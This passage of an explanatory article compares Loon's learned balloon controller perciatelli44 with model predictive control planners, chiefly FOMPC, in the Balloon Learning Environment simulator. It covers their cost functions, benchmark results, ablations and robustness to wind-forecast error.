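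With the same training budget, one of the new networks matched perciatelli44 and another, R2D6, surpassed it. Unlike perciatelli44, R2D6 had a memory of earlier steps in the flight. It also used several other newer techniques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of memory.

The researchers got the best results with an even simpler method, which was to continue training perciatelli44's existing weights in the BLE. The fine-tuned controller beat both students, so perciatelli44 could be improved without changing its network, at least in this simulator.

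### Planning instead of learning

These comparisons were all between learned controllers. Loon had also compared its learned controller with a planner, but that planner used optimistic tree search, whose weaknesses the company already knew. A better planner might have been harder to beat.

Model predictive control is a standard way to build a controller that plans ahead. The controller uses a model of the vehicle to make a plan, carries out the first part, and then plans again from wherever the vehicle has ended up. Fan, Deng and colleagues took this approach in *Station-Keeping Control of Stratospheric Balloons Based on Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization* (2024). Their controller planned up to four hours ahead and replanned every 30 minutes. It used neural networks to forecast the wind and planned within hard limits on battery charge and superpressure. In simulation it beat a greedy controller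 and A*, a common route-finding algorithm, but the researchers did not test it against a learned controller.

Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues did so in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*. Their planner, FOMPC, looks 12 hours ahead. A plan consists of 240 numbers, one for each three-minute step, which range from −1 for full pumping to 1 for full venting. Instead of searching through possible plans, FOMPC starts with one reasonable plan and improves all 240 numbers together:

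1. It estimates the wind at each altitude from the forecast and the balloon's own measurements, using the same statistical method as WindGP. For the next 12 hours, it assumes that the wind at each altitude will be the same everywhere.
2. It drafts 100 plans that each take the balloon to a random altitude and roughly keep it there. It also considers the previous plan and one that barely moves the balloon.
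3. It simulates all of these plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost.
4. It calculates how a small change to each of the 240 numbers would affect the cost, adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to 100 times.
5. It flies the first 72 minutes of the plan and then starts again.

The method is named for the fourth step, because these rates of change are first-order derivatives. The researchers rewrote the BLE's balloon model in JAX, a programming tool that calculates derivatives automatically.

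Suppose, as an invented example, that three extra minutes of pumping lower the balloon by 50 Pa, to where the wind blows 0.1 m/s more strongly toward the station. This change would bring the balloon 4.3 km closer by the end of the 12-hour plan if made at the start, but only 0.36 km closer if made with an hour left. The derivatives give the planner these effects, so it doesn't have to try each change separately.

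The cost at each step is:

cost = x² + y² + 2,500 · b

Here x and y are the balloon's east–west and north–south distances from the station, in kilometers. The battery penalty b is close to 0 when the battery is well charged, 0.5 at 10% charge and close to 1 when it is nearly empty. A nearly empty battery is therefore penalized as much as being 50 km from the station.

This cost doesn't match TWR50 very well. Suppose one plan keeps a balloon 45 km from its station for 12 hours, and another keeps it at 10 km for nine hours and at 60 km for three. The first has a TWR50 of 100% and an average cost of 2,025. The second has a TWR50 of 75% but an average cost of 975, so FOMPC would choose the second plan. Perciatelli44's reward would be higher for the first.

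### How much better was the planner?

FOMPC scored higher despite this mismatch. The table gives the averages over 10,000 trials, in which both controllers faced the same winds.

| Measure | FOMPC | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| TWR50 | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Total reward, by perciatelli44's own formula | 513 | 426 |
| Battery-safety violations per trial | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per decision | 0.131 seconds | 0.0011 seconds |

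The lead of 7.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on each score is less than 0.7 points. FOMPC also reached the simulator's battery limit less often, so it did not stay in range by overusing the pump.

FOMPC took about 120 times as much computing per decision, but this hardly matters for a balloon, which needs a decision only every three minutes. At 0.131 seconds per decision, one computer like the one in the tests could steer more than 1,300 balloons, many times the number in Loon's fleet. FOMPC also needed no training.

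Pasetsky and colleagues varied one setting at a time to find out what the result depended on.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on TWR50 | Versions that beat perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead it plans | 1.5 to 24 hours | Rises up to 12 hours, then falls | All except 1.5 hours |
| Time between new plans | 36 minutes to 9.6 hours | Rises with more frequent planning | All except 9.6 hours |
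| Random starting plans | 1 to 250 | Rises, but by less and less | All |
| Detail of the balloon model | Five levels | Rises, but by less and less | All |
| Wind estimate | Four kinds | Higher when corrected by measurements | All |

One version used the full forecast, including how winds would change over time and from place to place, but did not correct it with the balloon's measurements. Surprisingly, it did worse than the default, which corrected the winds at the balloon's position and assumed they would stay the same for 12 hours. An accurate estimate of the nearby wind was apparently more useful than a detailed but uncorrected forecast. A mixture of the two versions did slightly better than either.

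FOMPC won even though, unlike StationSeeker and perciatelli44, it ignored the uncertainty of the wind estimates and gave no credit for exploration. Perhaps a balloon that changes altitude to follow FOMPC's plans measures enough of the wind along the way.

### Was it a fair opponent?

By default, FOMPC used the simulator's own balloon model, so it could predict exactly how fast the balloon would climb and how much power the pump would use. No planner would have that advantage in flight, where pumps wear out and envelopes may leak. It is reassuring that even a version with constant pumping rates, which ignored temperature and battery changes, beat perciatelli44. But the researchers took those constant rates from the simulator as well.

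Perciatelli44, however, was flying in a different simulator from the one it had trained in. The fine-tuned version is a better test of what a learned controller can do in the BLE, but Google has not released it. Pasetsky and colleagues estimate its score at about 34% from Agarwal and colleagues' results and about 38% from a chart in Google's announcement. FOMPC would lead by more than five points if the lower figure is right, but by only 1.4 points, or about 20 minutes a day, if the higher one is. Pasetsky and colleagues expect FOMPC's best settings to do somewhat better than the default, but nobody can run it and the fine-tuned controller in the same winds without access to the latter.

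Fine-tuning also helps explain why perciatelli44 lost. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that its network may have been unable to represent a good long-range strategy or may not have trained for long enough, but they say they can't tell which from their experiments. Since the same network improves with more training in the BLE, its design can't be the whole explanation. They propose training the network to imitate FOMPC. If it could learn to match FOMPC, the original training would be at fault.

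FOMPC's main weakness, which Loon also found in tree search, is that it assumes its wind estimate is correct. Replanning every 72 minutes limits the damage, because errors in the estimate often show up while the balloon can still turn back. The version that waited 9.6 hours between plans probably did so badly because it often corrected these errors too late.

To test this weakness, the researchers increased the wind noise. FOMPC's lead shrank, and perciatelli44 overtook it at about three times the normal level. If the normal noise produces errors of about 4.5 m/s, the average Loon measured for current ECMWF winds, the two would perform equally well at about 13.5 m/s, which is much larger than ordinary forecast errors. The crossover point is approximate because it comes from 100 trials at each noise level. The test also made the errors larger without changing their pattern, so it doesn't show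 how FOMPC would perform in gravity waves that turn the wind within minutes.

The researchers also tried another modern planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which did less well. It samples hundreds of random plans and blends them, giving more weight to the better ones. MPPI scored about the same as perciatelli44, but in 92 of 1,000 trials the balloon's pressure rose too high and the flight ended early. Neither FOMPC nor perciatelli44 ended a flight early in those trials.

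### Does this undermine the case for learning?

Bellemare and colleagues argued that conventional methods could not adequately solve station-keeping. As Saunders and colleagues summarize the argument, the effect of each decision on a balloon's distance from its station is too complicated for standard model predictive control. No simple formula describes the uncertainty of the wind, so a planner can't calculate what it would gain by exploring. Searching through enough plans would also take too much computing.

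FOMPC weakens this argument considerably. It uses derivatives to handle the complicated effects of each decision, replans frequently instead of making calculations about uncertainty, and needs only a fraction of a second of computing per decision. Loon's good reasons for distrusting the planners it had tried don't apply equally to every planner. The 2020 result is fairly read as showing that learning beat StationSeeker and tree search, the alternatives Loon had at the time.

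The learned controller's advantage over StationSeeker held up in real winds, with real pumps and batteries, while FOMPC has been tested only in simulation, so its results there don't show that Loon should have used it. None of the BLE results repeats the Pacific test. Repeating it would require several balloons at the same station, some under each controller, ideally in a season with less favorable winds.

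Other groups have flown learned controllers, though on easier tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation*, Jeger, Lawrance and colleagues trained a controller in simulation and then used it to fly a small autonomous balloon outdoors six times. The balloon traveled about 10 km per flight and came within 360 m of its target on average. The controller worked in real winds that its designers had not chosen, but it only had to reach a point, not stay near one for weeks.
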